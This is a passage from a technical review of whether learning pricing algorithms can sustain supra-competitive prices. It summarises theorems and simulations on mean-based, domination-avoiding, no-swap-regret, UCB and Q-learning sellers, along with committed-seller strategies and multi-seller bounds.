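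This also shows why mean-based learners cannot sustain the collusive CCE from the simple market, in which both sellers charge the same random price. Against that pattern, always charging 1 would earn on average only about half as much as always charging the next price down, because a price of 1 ties in the rounds that the lower price would win outright. A mean-based learner therefore cannot keep charging 1, but the most profitable version of the pattern needs both sellers to charge 1 in more than a third of rounds.

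The pattern still fails if the sellers give up the top price. Suppose both follow the ten-round script that approximates this CCE, but charge 0.9 wherever the script has 1.0. A fixed price of 0.9 then earns 1.8 per cycle, while a fixed price of 0.8 earns 3.6, so the new top price, like the old one, earns less than a lower fixed price would.

External regret does not capture any of this because it compares what the seller actually earned with what a fixed price would have earned. The sellers in the script earn a lot at 1.0 because each charges it exactly when the other does. A mean-based learner instead evaluates 1.0 by how that price would have done over all rounds, including the many in which the rival was cheaper. It therefore cannot maintain the correlation between the two sellers' prices that a collusive CCE depends on.

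Bichler and colleagues turn the argument into a theorem for all finite games. If every player uses a mean-based algorithm, then with probability one the share of rounds in which all of them play "correlated rationalizable" actions goes to one. An action is correlated rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players' actions that gives weight only to actions that are themselves correlated rationalizable. The belief may allow for correlation among several opponents' actions. In a finite game, these are exactly the actions that remain after repeatedly removing any action that some other action, or random mixture of actions, always beats.

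The theorem also holds when profits are noisy and when players use different algorithms or start at different times. Its implications for prices depend on demand. With identical Bertrand sellers and demand that falls as the price rises, only the lowest price on the grid survives, if it is above cost and the steps are not too coarse. With linear demand, at most the two grid prices on either side of the competitive price survive. Bichler and colleagues checked the case of logit demand only numerically.

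*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for the simple market itself. When both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms, they end up at the few lowest prices on the grid, whatever prices they start at.

### Tests on programs that see only their own profit

The theorem leaves a gap in practice. For sellers that see only their own profit, the known mean-based versions of Exp3 go on trying prices at random for so long that Bichler and colleagues call them impractical. They therefore tested four faster algorithms that lack the guarantee:

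- Exp3 with a fixed rate of exploration.
- Epsilon-greedy, which usually charges the price with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random.
- Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution for the profit at each price, draws a value from each distribution, and charges the price with the highest draw.
- UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds to each price's average a bonus that is larger for prices it has rarely tried, and charges the price with the highest total.

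Bichler and colleagues paired these algorithms in every combination and ran each pair in five markets. Three markets had identical sellers, one each with all-or-nothing, linear and logit demand. The other two had unequal sellers, for instance with costs of 0.5 and 1.0 under logit demand. Each seller chose among 21 prices, and each experiment had ten runs of 250,000 rounds. They scored the final prices on an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

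Only UCB playing against itself produced clearly supra-competitive prices, probably because two copies of a nearly deterministic rule tend to try the same prices at the same time. Every other pairing ended close to the competitive outcome, although UCB with epsilon-greedy was slightly above it. Under linear demand, two copies of Exp3 were near the competitive price after about 50,000 rounds, and two copies of Thompson sampling got there sooner. Prices in the UCB pairs kept moving erratically and differed widely from run to run, so a seller could not have counted on the extra profit.

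Adding sellers lowered UCB's prices, but in markets with linear demand where all ten sellers used UCB, prices were still above the competitive level. Replacing one UCB seller with a different algorithm lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. In ten-seller markets that mixed UCB and Exp3, prices rose above the competitive level only when most sellers used UCB. Bichler and colleagues write in the abstract of the published article that UCB's high prices vanish as the number of sellers grows, which is a stronger claim than their experiments support.

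They also tried a more realistic market, based on a demand model and sample data for American breakfast cereals. It had five firms and 24 products, and a separate program set the price of each product for 500,000 rounds. In one of the two local markets they chose, prices rose steeply at first and then fell steadily. Prices converged much more slowly in the other.

Bichler and colleagues conclude that the risk of algorithmic collusion "is often overstated". They point out that most of the alarming experiments use Q-learning, and that nobody has shown it to be common in pricing software. Their conclusion is fair for the algorithms they tested, but it rests on simulations, because the theorem covers none of the four. It also assumes that commercial programs resemble the three that ended at competitive prices.

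### Domination-avoiding learners

A small change to an algorithm can stop it from being mean-based. Multiplicative weights is mean-based with a constant learning rate, but a program meant to run indefinitely normally lowers the rate over time, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$. The first quarter of the rounds then carries half of the total influence. Suppose one price earned 1 more per round than another during that first quarter, and 0.5 less per round since. Its plain average is now 0.125 lower, but its weight is still far higher, so the program keeps charging it.

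Nisan and Zerah therefore work with a weaker requirement. A price $p$ is $\delta$-dominated at time $t$ if a single other price would have earned strictly more than $p$ in all but a share $\delta$ of the rounds so far. An algorithm is domination-avoiding if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a $\delta>0$ such that in any sufficiently long run it is expected to choose $\delta$-dominated prices in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of rounds, whatever the opponents do. The learner only has to give up prices that have almost always been worse than some particular alternative, regardless of how much worse.

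Multiplicative weights with a falling learning rate meets this standard, because a price that has done worse than another in nearly every round is behind however the rounds are weighted. All mean-based learners meet it too, with the usual adjustment for those designed for a fixed number of rounds. All no-swap-regret learners also meet it, because a program that kept choosing a price that nearly always did worse than a particular alternative would have gained by swapping one for the other. Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in 2019 that no-swap-regret learners cannot be mean-based. Programs that keep a separate domination-avoiding learner for each of finitely many situations, such as each price the rival might have charged in the previous round, meet the standard too.

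Theorem 2 of Nisan and Zerah is the counterpart of the result by Bichler and colleagues. If all players in a finite game are domination-avoiding, then any action that repeated elimination of dominated actions would remove is played in a vanishing share of rounds. The proof follows the same cascade, in which rivals nearly stop playing an action, actions that were good only against it start losing in nearly every round, and the learners drop those actions too.

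Elimination here removes only actions that are dominated by a single other action, rather than by a mixture, and this is enough under logit demand. In the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues, the monopoly price is 1.93 and the price one step lower is 1.89. If the rival charges 1.93, a seller earns 0.353 at 1.89 and 0.338 at 1.93. If the rival charges the competitive price of 1.47, the seller earns 0.127 at 1.89 and 0.118 at 1.93. The seller also earns more at 1.89 against every rival price in between. Prices that are too low are eliminated as well, because a seller gains by raising them.

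Corollary 3 covers two identical sellers with logit demand. On any grid whose range includes the competitive price, the share of rounds in which a seller's price is within two grid steps of the competitive price goes to one. This bound is loose on a coarse grid. With fifteen prices spaced evenly from the competitive to the monopoly price in the baseline market, the lowest three are within two steps, and two sellers both charging the third-lowest would have a profit gain of about 23 percent.

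Nisan and Zerah found no such gain in their simulations. They ran multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader in the baseline market for a million rounds, with fifteen prices and a learning rate of 0.005, and both algorithms converged to the competitive price. In every round, the algorithms were told what each of the fifteen prices would have earned, unlike the programs in the main experiments of Bichler and colleagues.

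The title *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* is too broad in one respect, because domination avoidance, the weaker requirement, does not prevent collusion in the all-or-nothing market. A price of 1.0 and a price of 0.9 both earn nothing against a cheaper rival, so neither is strictly better in those rounds. In the ten-round script, no price beats any of the script's prices in more than 70 percent of rounds. Two sellers could therefore follow the script forever and still count as domination-avoiding, provided the algorithm they fall back on is also domination-avoiding. Mean-based and no-swap-regret learners cannot follow the script forever, but for other domination-avoiding learners the guarantee against collusion depends on smoother demand.

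### Slow convergence, unequal costs and other rivals

All these theorems describe the long run, which can take a very large number of rounds to reach. The bound that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove on the number of rounds grows in proportion to $k^{3k}$ for $k$ prices. For 20 prices, the smallest grid they consider, this factor is about $10^{78}$. A learner that averages over its whole history needs a much longer history at each stage of the elimination to outweigh what came before, and their proof lengthens it by a factor of $k^3$ per stage. Learning is far quicker in the simulations, but even a million rounds would take more than a century for a seller that changes its price once an hour.

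An early monopoly can also keep prices high in practice. In another experiment by Bichler and colleagues, with logit demand, one seller had the market to itself for the first 50,000 of 250,000 rounds and learned to charge a high price. It began cutting its price as soon as a second seller arrived, but neither Exp3 nor Thompson sampling had brought prices all the way down to the competitive level by the end. Bichler and colleagues observed that a program's experience during its monopoly can weigh so heavily against low prices that it almost never tries them again. Their theorem allows for staggered entry, so a mean-based learner would eventually reach the competitive price, but buyers would pay more in the meantime.

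The sharpest results also assume identical sellers. When costs differ, elimination may leave many possible prices, and how fast each program learns can then determine the outcome. In Maiti and colleagues' experiments with no-swap-regret learners, the usual market price could be well below the higher-cost seller's cost, and it depended on both learning rates. This is probably because a high-cost seller that is being undercut sells nothing at any price above its rival's, so it has no reason to prefer one of those prices to another. It may therefore stay at a fairly low price, which keeps the low-cost seller's price low too. If the high-cost seller learns faster, it has time to move away from loss-making prices before its rival settles below it.

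This variation makes particular prices hard to predict, but it gives little reason to worry about collusion. The surprising prices were low, and Maiti and colleagues prove that whenever two no-swap-regret learners with unequal costs compete for all-or-nothing demand, the high-cost seller's profit goes to zero.

The guarantees do not cover far-sighted programs, and Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation of their result. A domination-avoiding learner has to give up a price that nearly always earns less in the current round, even if charging it would bring higher profits later. Q-learning is designed to accept lower profits now in exchange for higher profits later. Domination-avoiding learners may also remember the rival's last price, so that memory does not distinguish Q-learning from them.

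Finally, every seller has to use a suitable algorithm. The cascade starts only if the rival also gives up its high prices. If the rival keeps charging them in a fixed share of rounds, a high price may give a mean-based learner its highest average payoff, and the learner will keep charging that price as long as the rival's pattern lasts. The experiments with mixed algorithms are some reassurance, since most combinations did become competitive. But every rival in them was a learning program, and none had been chosen to exploit how the other seller learns.

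## The case that one committed seller is enough to raise prices

A seller whose rival runs a learning program can set its own pricing strategy in advance and let the program adapt. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that this can bring prices close to the monopoly level even if the seller draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution. Such a seller never reacts to its rival, so its pricing cannot contain a threat. Their argument treats deploying an algorithm as a commitment, because a seller that installs pricing software ties itself, at least for a while, to what the software does.

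### How a fixed distribution draws a learner upwards

Take the simple Bertrand market again. In each round the committed seller draws a new price $x$ with

$$\Pr(x\ge t)=\frac Bt\qquad\text{for } B\le t\le 1 .$$

This is the distribution from the collusive CCE. In that equilibrium both sellers charged the same price in every round, but here the committed seller draws its price alone and the learner cannot predict it. As before, every fixed price from $B$ to just below 1 earns the learner the same average profit, $B$. The learner might therefore settle on $B$, win every round and leave the committed seller with nothing.

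To prevent this, the committed seller charges 1 outright in a small extra share $\varepsilon$ of rounds. A fixed price $p$ now earns $(1-\varepsilon)B+\varepsilon p$, which is highest just below 1. The learner settles there and makes the sale whenever the committed seller charges 1. This happens with probability of about $B$, so the learner earns about $B$. The committed seller makes the sale in all other rounds and earns about

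$$\int_B^1 t\cdot\frac{B}{t^2}\,dt=B\ln\frac1B .$$

This is largest at $B=1/e$, where each seller earns about 0.37 and buyers pay about 0.74 on average. The most profitable CCE has the same average price, because the lower of the two prices follows the same distribution in both cases.

The committed seller needs little precision, as a version with ten prices shows. Suppose it draws its price from 20 equally likely entries. The first row below shows how these entries are distributed over the ten prices, and the second shows the learner's expected earnings over 20 rounds at each fixed price.

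| Price | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed seller's entries | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Learner's profit | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.85 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 4.0 |

The learner's best price is 0.9, which earns 0.36 per round. The committed seller averages 0.315, and buyers pay 0.675.

Learning this can take a long time. Each round at a price other than 0.9 costs the learner at least 0.01 in expected profit, so a learner with total regret $R$ can have at most $100R$ such rounds. The bound for exponential weights allows a total regret of about 3,000 after a million rounds, so the learner could set other prices in up to 30 percent of them. With a stronger tilt, the learner would learn faster, but the committed seller would lose some profit.

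### What the theorems guarantee

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study a setting in which one seller deploys a no-regret learner and the other then chooses how to price against it. They prove that the second seller can secure a share of the monopoly profit just by picking prices uniformly at random, and that this share does not shrink as the price grid becomes finer. Against uniform prices, the learner could earn at least 0.2 per round by always charging 0.5, so it has no reason to settle on any price below 0.2. The random seller therefore wins enough rounds to earn at least 6/625, or about 0.01, per round.

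The learner provably shares the gains too. A rival that earns $c$ per round must have charged at least $c/2$ in at least a fraction $c/2$ of rounds. A learner that always charged $c/2$ would have won or tied those rounds and earned at least $c^2/8$ per round on average, so a no-regret learner earned at least about that much. This step holds for any rival, including one that reacts to the learner. Prices therefore stay well above cost whenever the rival does at least as well as it would by pricing at random.

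Together, the proved constants guarantee the learner only about 0.00001 per round, but the real effects are far larger. On a fine grid, the best reply to uniform prices is 0.5, which earns the learner 0.25 and the random seller 0.125, for an average price of 0.375. For grids of up to 200 prices, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the committed seller's best distribution and found profits near $1/e$ for each seller, with average prices approaching $2/e$. They did not prove that this pattern holds for every grid. They also extended the two theorems to logit demand, but only in a version where every buyer must buy and prices cannot exceed 1.

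Their third result is that an algorithm with no swap regret and a commitment to the best fixed distribution form an approximate Nash equilibrium, even if the sellers choose them at the same time. Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in 2019 that no opponent can earn noticeably more against such a learner in the long run than it would by committing to that distribution. The learner cannot do better either, because no strategy against a fixed distribution beats playing a best reply in every round. Calvano and colleagues, following Harrington, link high prices without punishment to a failure to optimise, but in this equilibrium neither seller punishes and both optimise.

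The result also shows that competition between two no-swap-regret learners is unstable. The table gives one seller's profit per round in the simple market on a fine grid when each seller chooses either such a learner or the fixed distribution with $B=1/e$.

| | Rival learns | Rival uses the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Seller learns | about 0 | 0.37 |
| Seller uses the distribution | 0.37 | 0.30 |

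Each seller does best by choosing the strategy its rival does not use, either learning or the fixed distribution. If both learned, competition would eliminate their profits, and either could avoid this by switching to the fixed distribution.

### Why the learner passes a regret test and its rival fails

The committed seller draws its prices independently of the learner's, so the learner's own price gives no information about what its rival will charge. Replacing some of its prices with others cannot earn the learner more than the best reply it already plays in nearly every round, so both its external regret and its swap regret vanish.

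The committed seller has large regret. The learner charges just below 1, so the committed seller could have taken every sale by always charging one step less, earning nearly 1 per round instead of 0.37. In the ten-price version, a fixed price of 0.8 would have earned it 16 over 20 rounds instead of 6.3. But regret is calculated with the learner's prices held fixed. If the committed seller charged 0.8 throughout, the learner would eventually lower its prices too, so most of the apparent gain would not last.

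An audit based on regret would thus clear the learner and flag its rival. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, Hartline objects that such cases are not collusion, because "collusion is a two-way thing" that either side must be able to refuse. Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, points out that a seller can have regret just by being "kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal. Neither disputes the mathematics, which is consistent with both views. The learner only responds well to its rival's prices, yet buyers pay twice what they would if the rival priced uniformly at random.

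### When both sellers meet some regret standard

Requiring the second seller to have no external regret rules out the fixed distribution but does not guarantee low prices. Maiti and colleagues prove (Theorem 2.3) that a no-swap-regret learner and a no-regret learner can sustain high prices when demand is constant and costs are equal.

The committed seller's distribution can be used to build an outcome of this kind. Let the first seller's price $y$ vary at random with $\Pr(y\ge t)=B/t$. The second seller's price depends on $y$. With probability $1/e$ it is just above $y$, and otherwise it comes from the committed seller's distribution, scaled down so that the top is $y$ instead of 1. At every $y$ the first seller faces a small copy of the earlier problem, so it cannot gain by replacing $y$ with another price, and its swap regret is zero. Both sellers earn $y/e$ on average. The second seller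 could earn $B$ with a fixed price, and its average profit from the pattern is

$$\frac{B}{e}\left(1+\ln\frac1B\right).$$

This is at least $B$ when $B\le e^{1-e}$, or about 0.18. At that limit, each seller earns 0.18 and buyers pay 0.36, which is about half what they pay with an unrestricted committed seller but still far above the competitive price.

Theorem 2.8 extends the result to some markets with unequal costs, whichever seller has no swap regret. In these markets, the high-cost seller also keeps a fixed share of its monopoly profit, which it would lose if both sellers had no swap regret. Both theorems are again existence results. Maiti and colleagues leave open whether every no-swap-regret learner has a no-regret opponent that can keep prices high against it.

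*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives a more concrete example. Two sellers with no costs offer different products. Each charges 1, 2 or 3, and the buyer always buys one of the products. The table gives the profits of seller 1 and seller 2, omitting some very small amounts.

| Seller 1's price | Seller 2 at 1 | Seller 2 at 2 | Seller 2 at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
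| 1 | 0.615, 0.385 | 0.85, 0.30 | 0.87, 0.385 |
| 2 | 0.77, 0.615 | 1.23, 0.77 | 1.70, 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.615, 0.795 | 1.155, 1.23 | 1.845, 1.155 |

In the most profitable CE, both sellers charge 2. Seller 2 uses a mean-based learner, and seller 1 exploits its long memory by charging 1 for 1,000 rounds and then 3 for 1,100. (The proof uses much longer runs in the same proportion.) After the first phase, the learner's running profit totals are 385 for a price of 1, 300 for a price of 2 and just under 385 for a price of 3. Once seller 1 switches, a price of 3 almost immediately has the highest total. A price of 2 would now earn more per round, 1.23 against 1.155 for a price of 3, but its total starts 85 lower and would take about 1,133 rounds to catch up. Seller 1 stops charging 3 shortly before that.

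Both sellers charge 3 in slightly more than half of rounds, and both earn 2.4 percent more profit than if they had always charged 2. The best fixed price for each would have been 3, which would have earned exactly the same profit as their actual prices, so neither has external regret. Both have swap regret, because seller 1 should have charged 2 instead of 1 in the first phase and seller 2 should have charged 2 instead of 3 in the second.

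The scheme harms buyers only slightly. They pay an average of 2.05 instead of 2, because low prices in the first phase offset most of the increase in the second. The scheme also requires seller 1 to know the market and its rival's type of algorithm. It matters mainly because it shows that one mean-based learner does not ensure competitive prices, even if the other seller has no external regret.

### Markets with more than two sellers

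Competition is harder to avoid when several sellers learn. Theorem 2.4 of Maiti and colleagues shows that if three or more sellers offer the same good at equal cost, and at least two have no swap regret, every seller's profit stays within the one-price-step limit that holds in a CE. A committed third seller cannot prevent this. If it charges a high price, the two learners compete for the sale, and if it undercuts them, the market price falls further.

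A single learner makes less difference when there are many sellers. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) start from $N$ pricing agents whose strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game and can hold the price at the monopoly level. One seller then replaces its agent with manual pricing, which they model as no-regret play. The other agents keep their strategies.

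In equilibrium, no seller can gain by changing its strategy, so a seller that earned $c$ per round before the switch earns at most about $c$ afterwards. Because it now has no regret, the others' lowest price can exceed $p$ in at most a share $c/p$ of rounds, as in a CCE. This limits the average market price to $c(1+\ln\frac1c)$. If the sellers had shared the monopoly profit equally, then $c=1/N$ and the limit is

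$$\frac{1+\ln N}{N}.$$

That is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.52 with five, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. The theorem covers any seller that switches if its profit was no higher than the median, and for such a seller the limit is at most twice as large. The restriction matters because the price can stay near 1 if the most profitable seller switches. In one equilibrium, that seller charges one step below 1 and takes every sale while the others threaten each other into staying at 1, and it would price the same way after switching.

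Collina and colleagues show that prices can reach the equal-share limit. Their agents charge 1 until someone departs, after which one designated agent draws its price from the distribution with tail $B/t$ and the rest stay at 1. With two sellers they set $B$ to 1/2 instead of $1/e$, so the price can be 0.85 rather than 0.74. The distribution now serves as a punishment that keeps prices high while ensuring that no one profits by triggering it.

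When $M$ sellers use no-regret learning, the average price is at most $M/e^{M-1}$ whatever the remaining sellers do. This is also the maximum for a market with only $M$ no-regret learners, so adding sellers who do not learn cannot raise the maximum.

The bound for a single switcher holds only if the other agents cannot revise their strategies. If they can form a new equilibrium once they know who has switched, the price can stay near 1 for any number of sellers. For example, the remaining agents might keep each other's prices at 1 by threatening a price war, while letting the switcher sell just below them. This kind of high price relies on threats, because agents that sold nothing at 1 would otherwise have a strong incentive to cut their prices.

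### Whether real sellers can commit

A seller committed to the fixed distribution must be patient. In every round, it could take the whole market at almost the monopoly price, but it has to hold back because the learner would eventually follow. If the learner averages over a long history, that may take a long time. The equilibrium result also requires a no-swap-regret learner. Against a mean-based learner, a seller may do better by changing its prices over time, as in the example with three prices.

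A more realistic committed seller would fix one price. This fails in an all-or-nothing market, because the learner charges one step less and takes every sale, but it can work under logit demand. In the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues, each seller earns 0.223 at the competitive price of 1.47. If one seller commits to about 1.64, the learner's best reply is about 1.55. The committed seller's profit rises to 0.237 and the learner's to 0.295, so commitment is profitable, though the learner gains more from it.

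Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, find the same asymmetry between sellers that update their prices at different speeds. The slower seller is in effect committed to its price between updates. When each seller's best price rises with its rival's, as in most estimated demand models, the faster seller charges less and earns more. Sellers that can choose how often to reprice still end up with different speeds, because even the slower one earns more than it would by matching its rival's speed.

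A seller can also commit by giving its own program false information. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users who report their costs or valuations to no-regret agents that play for them. They prove that a player with a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the other player does) can gain by misreporting if committing first would change the outcome and the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports. The agent optimises for the false numbers, so it sticks to a strategy that its user would be tempted to abandon. In the baseline logit market, a seller could reach the outcome with prices of 1.64 and 1.55 by telling its program that its cost is 1.24 instead of 1. If the rival also overstated its cost, both prices would rise further.

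This strategy doesn't always harm buyers. Kolumbus and Nisan also consider two firms that choose quantities, each with a cost of 0.5, in a market where the price is 1 minus total output. If both report their costs honestly, the price is 0.67 and each firm earns 0.028. A firm gains by understating its cost, because its agent then produces more and the rival's agent produces less. When both do this, the price falls to 0.60 and each earns only 0.020. Overstating costs also gains nothing when the firm with the lowest price takes every sale, since the honest rival undercuts. The companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), similarly finds that users of mean-based agents do best to report their valuations truthfully in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. But when the losing bidder still gets a less valuable advertising slot, strategic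 reports cut the auctioneer's share of the total value from 31 to 11 percent.

Even the speed of learning can serve as a commitment. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two sellers whose programs gradually shift from a high price to a low one. Prices always end up competitive, but each seller chooses its program's learning rate to maximise discounted profit along the way. If a seller gains more by cutting its price when its rival's price is low than when it is high, a fast learner makes its rival cut sooner. In one numerical example with a rival learning at rate 1, a seller does best at about 0.91. Under further conditions on profits, both sellers choose moderate rates in equilibrium and high prices last longer. If the gain from cutting is larger when the rival's price is high, a seller always does better by learning faster.

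Evidence that sellers deliberately steer rivals' software comes mainly from a legal case. According to Washington Monthly's *How Amazon's AI Algorithms Raise the Prices You Pay* (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission alleges that an Amazon executive devised an "anti-discounting" algorithm to avoid a perfectly competitive market, and predicted that prices would rise at Amazon and its competitors. The magazine also reports that Amazon tested how rivals' algorithms reacted and learned how to get them to raise prices. If this is accurate, a large seller can take the leading role that the theory requires. But an anti-discounting algorithm responds to rivals' prices, so the case provides little evidence on whether sellers raise prices with the unresponsive strategies that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study.

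## The case that collusion comes from foresight or faulty learning

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue against what they call a standard economic intuition, that high prices come either from threats or from some seller's failure to maximise its profit. The best-known simulations of algorithmic collusion fit that intuition, and Hartline sorts them into two families. In the first, programs that look ahead learn to punish price cuts. In the second, programs too simple to punish anyone misjudge what a lower price would earn. On either explanation, the high prices in these simulations have little to do with CCEs.

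### How a pricing program learns to look ahead

A Q-learning program keeps an estimate $Q(s,p)$ of the long-run value of charging price $p$ in state $s$. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, the state is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous round. With 15 prices there are 225 states, so each program keeps 3,375 estimates. It revises one of them after every round:

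$$Q(s,p)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit it has just earned, $s'$ is the new state, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The last term makes foresight possible. Suppose a price cut earns a good profit now but leads to a state in which the rival charges little. The estimates for that state will be low, which reduces the updated estimate for the price cut.

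The programs choose prices at random at first, then less and less often. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues study most closely, the chance of a random price is 67 percent after 100,000 rounds and 2 percent after a million. Q-learning provably finds the best strategy when the rules of its environment stay fixed, but they don't stay fixed when a rival is also learning. Calvano and colleagues therefore let the programs run until neither had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 rounds, and then examined what they had learned.

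They ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. In the middle of that range, sessions averaged 850,000 rounds. The profit gain was 70 to 90 percent of a full monopoly's for every combination, and 85 percent in the setting they studied most closely.

To find out what kept prices up, they forced one program to undercut for a single round, then let both programs follow their learned strategies. In a typical case, both sellers start out charging 1.78 and earning 0.322 each. The best one-round undercut, to about 1.60, raises the cheater's profit to 0.354. In the next round the rival drops its price to about 1.54 and the cheater prices just above that, which leaves each with a profit of about 0.25. This first round of punishment costs the cheater more than twice what it gained. Prices usually return to their old level within five to seven rounds. Across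 the whole experiment, the punishment made the undercut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

After a small undercut, both programs then charged even less than the undercut price, which a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not do. The programs also priced far lower when Calvano and colleagues weakened or removed the conditions that punishment requires. With the discount factor $\delta$ at 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 percent, and without memory of past prices it was only slightly above what rounding to the price grid would produce. In about half of the sessions, each program's strategy was an exact best reply to the other's along the path they followed, and on average a program earned only 0.2 percent less than it could have.

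Prices also stayed high under many changes to the market. The profit gain was 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four. When a seller entered and left at random, the gain fell below 60 percent and punishment was often too mild to deter undercutting. When the two products were identical, the gain still exceeded 77 percent. That market is the simple Bertrand market with a cost added, and its most profitable CCE gives two sellers a gain of about 74 percent on a fine grid. These programs therefore earned slightly more than the no-regret condition would allow.

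Timo Klein found that Q-learning led to prices above the competitive level in a different set-up, where two sellers take turns setting prices and each price holds for two periods. Calvano and colleagues point out that committing to a price in this way may itself make coordination easier, and that pricing software can usually change a price at once.

### Why the word "collusion" might require punishment

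The reason for requiring reward and punishment, as Harrington's definition does, is partly practical. If prices are high only because a program has not learned that undercutting is profitable, its owner has every reason to replace it, and the high prices should end without intervention. If undercutting would be unprofitable because the rival would retaliate, one owner adopting a better program would not end the high prices.

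Calvano and colleagues apply this test to an early experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which Q-learners chose quantities instead of prices. The programs restricted output, and restricted it even more when they had no memory and placed no weight on future profits. Punishment cannot explain that result, so Calvano and colleagues suspect that the programs failed to learn.

Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov reject the distinction, arguing that high prices harm buyers whatever strategy produces them, and Bichler and colleagues follow them on this point. The practical argument also assumes that owners can tell when their software is making a mistake. A seller that sees only its own profits, and sees that they are well above the competitive level, may have little reason to look for mistakes.

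### Experiments that coincide

The clearest case of a mistake involves UCB, the rule with a bonus for rarely tried prices. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, study two sellers that use UCB and ignore each other's prices. The paper's proof covers a market with two possible prices and no random variation in demand.

If the nine-price market from the start of the report allows only the prices 0.5 and 0.2, each seller earns 12.5 when both charge 0.5 and 8 when both charge 0.2. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 16 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, 0.2 therefore earns more whatever the other seller charges. UCB begins by trying each price once. If the sellers try them in the same order, each records 12.5 for the high price and 8 for the low one. If they try them in opposite orders, each records 0 for the high price and 16 for the low one.

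Either way, the two programs now have identical records, and because UCB is deterministic, they charge the same price in every later round. They get no more data on what undercutting earns, and in the second case the one observation that showed it has less and less effect on the average. Both programs' estimates of average profit settle at about 12.5 for a price of 0.5 and about 8 for 0.2, and the share of rounds in which they charge 0.2 goes to zero.

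Random demand can break the link by giving the two programs different records. Hansen and colleagues simulated a market with 91 prices, a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80, and varied the amount of noise in the sellers' profits. The table gives results for the last 1,000 of two million rounds. The bottom row compares each seller's profit with the most it could have earned against its rival's actual distribution of prices.

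| Signal relative to noise | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median price | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Share of best achievable profit | 95% | 96% | 89% | 83% | 81% |

The two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 3 percent of runs with the most noise and 69 percent of runs with the least. Two sellers that used epsilon-greedy, which experiments at random moments, stayed at about 0.41 regardless of the noise.

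Hansen and colleagues also looked for this pattern in Amazon prices for 830 products. The top two sellers tended to charge more relative to other sellers where demand was steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews. This fits their explanation, but they could not observe the sellers' costs or software, and other explanations are possible.

### Estimates that go out of date

Programs that experiment at random can become linked too. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analyse Q-learners with no memory of past prices and call the effect spontaneous coupling. The two-price market shows the logic, if the programs put no weight on future profit:

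1. Both charge 0.5, and each values that price at about 12.5.
2. Occasional experiments with 0.2 earn 16, so the estimate for 0.2 rises until one program switches to it. The other now earns nothing at 0.5 and soon switches as well.
3. Both earn 8, and their estimates for 0.2 fall. They rarely charge 0.5 any more, so their estimates for it still mostly reflect the rounds in which both charged it.
4. Once 0.2 looks worse than 0.5, they return to 0.5 and the cycle begins again.

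Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such cycles can occur in a prisoner's dilemma, the general form of this two-price game. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) notes that the proof applies when both programs explore at the same, moderate rate. The cycles disappear if a program updates its estimates for rare and common prices at the same speed, or if it learns each round what the other price would have earned. In the second case, it would learn in step 3 that 0.5 earns nothing against a rival at 0.2.

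This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, whose programs priced almost competitively without memory. *Learned Collusion* (2023) suggests that the results differ because experimentation dies out in Calvano and colleagues' design, while Banchio and Mantegazza's programs never stop experimenting. Once experimentation dies out, the estimates of programs without memory cannot support high prices. The mechanism is still in dispute. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) attributes the high prices to a random walk in the estimates instead of cycles, and finds that they last a long time but eventually end.

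Abada and Lambin blame too little exploration. According to Bichler and colleagues, Abada and Lambin's later work with Tchakarov found no collusion among Q-learners that explored enough, while Lambin showed in 2024 that high prices can arise even when the programs have no memory and so cannot punish rivals. But too little exploration is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, profit gains tended to be largest when exploration was extensive and learning was slow, although too much exploration or overly slow learning reduced them.

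### Sellers that ignore their rivals' prices

Much of the pricing software used in practice estimates demand only from the seller's own prices and sales. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) analyze the results of this approach when demand is linear and noisy. Each seller fits a straight line to its own past data and charges the price that looks best, plus a small random amount to keep learning.

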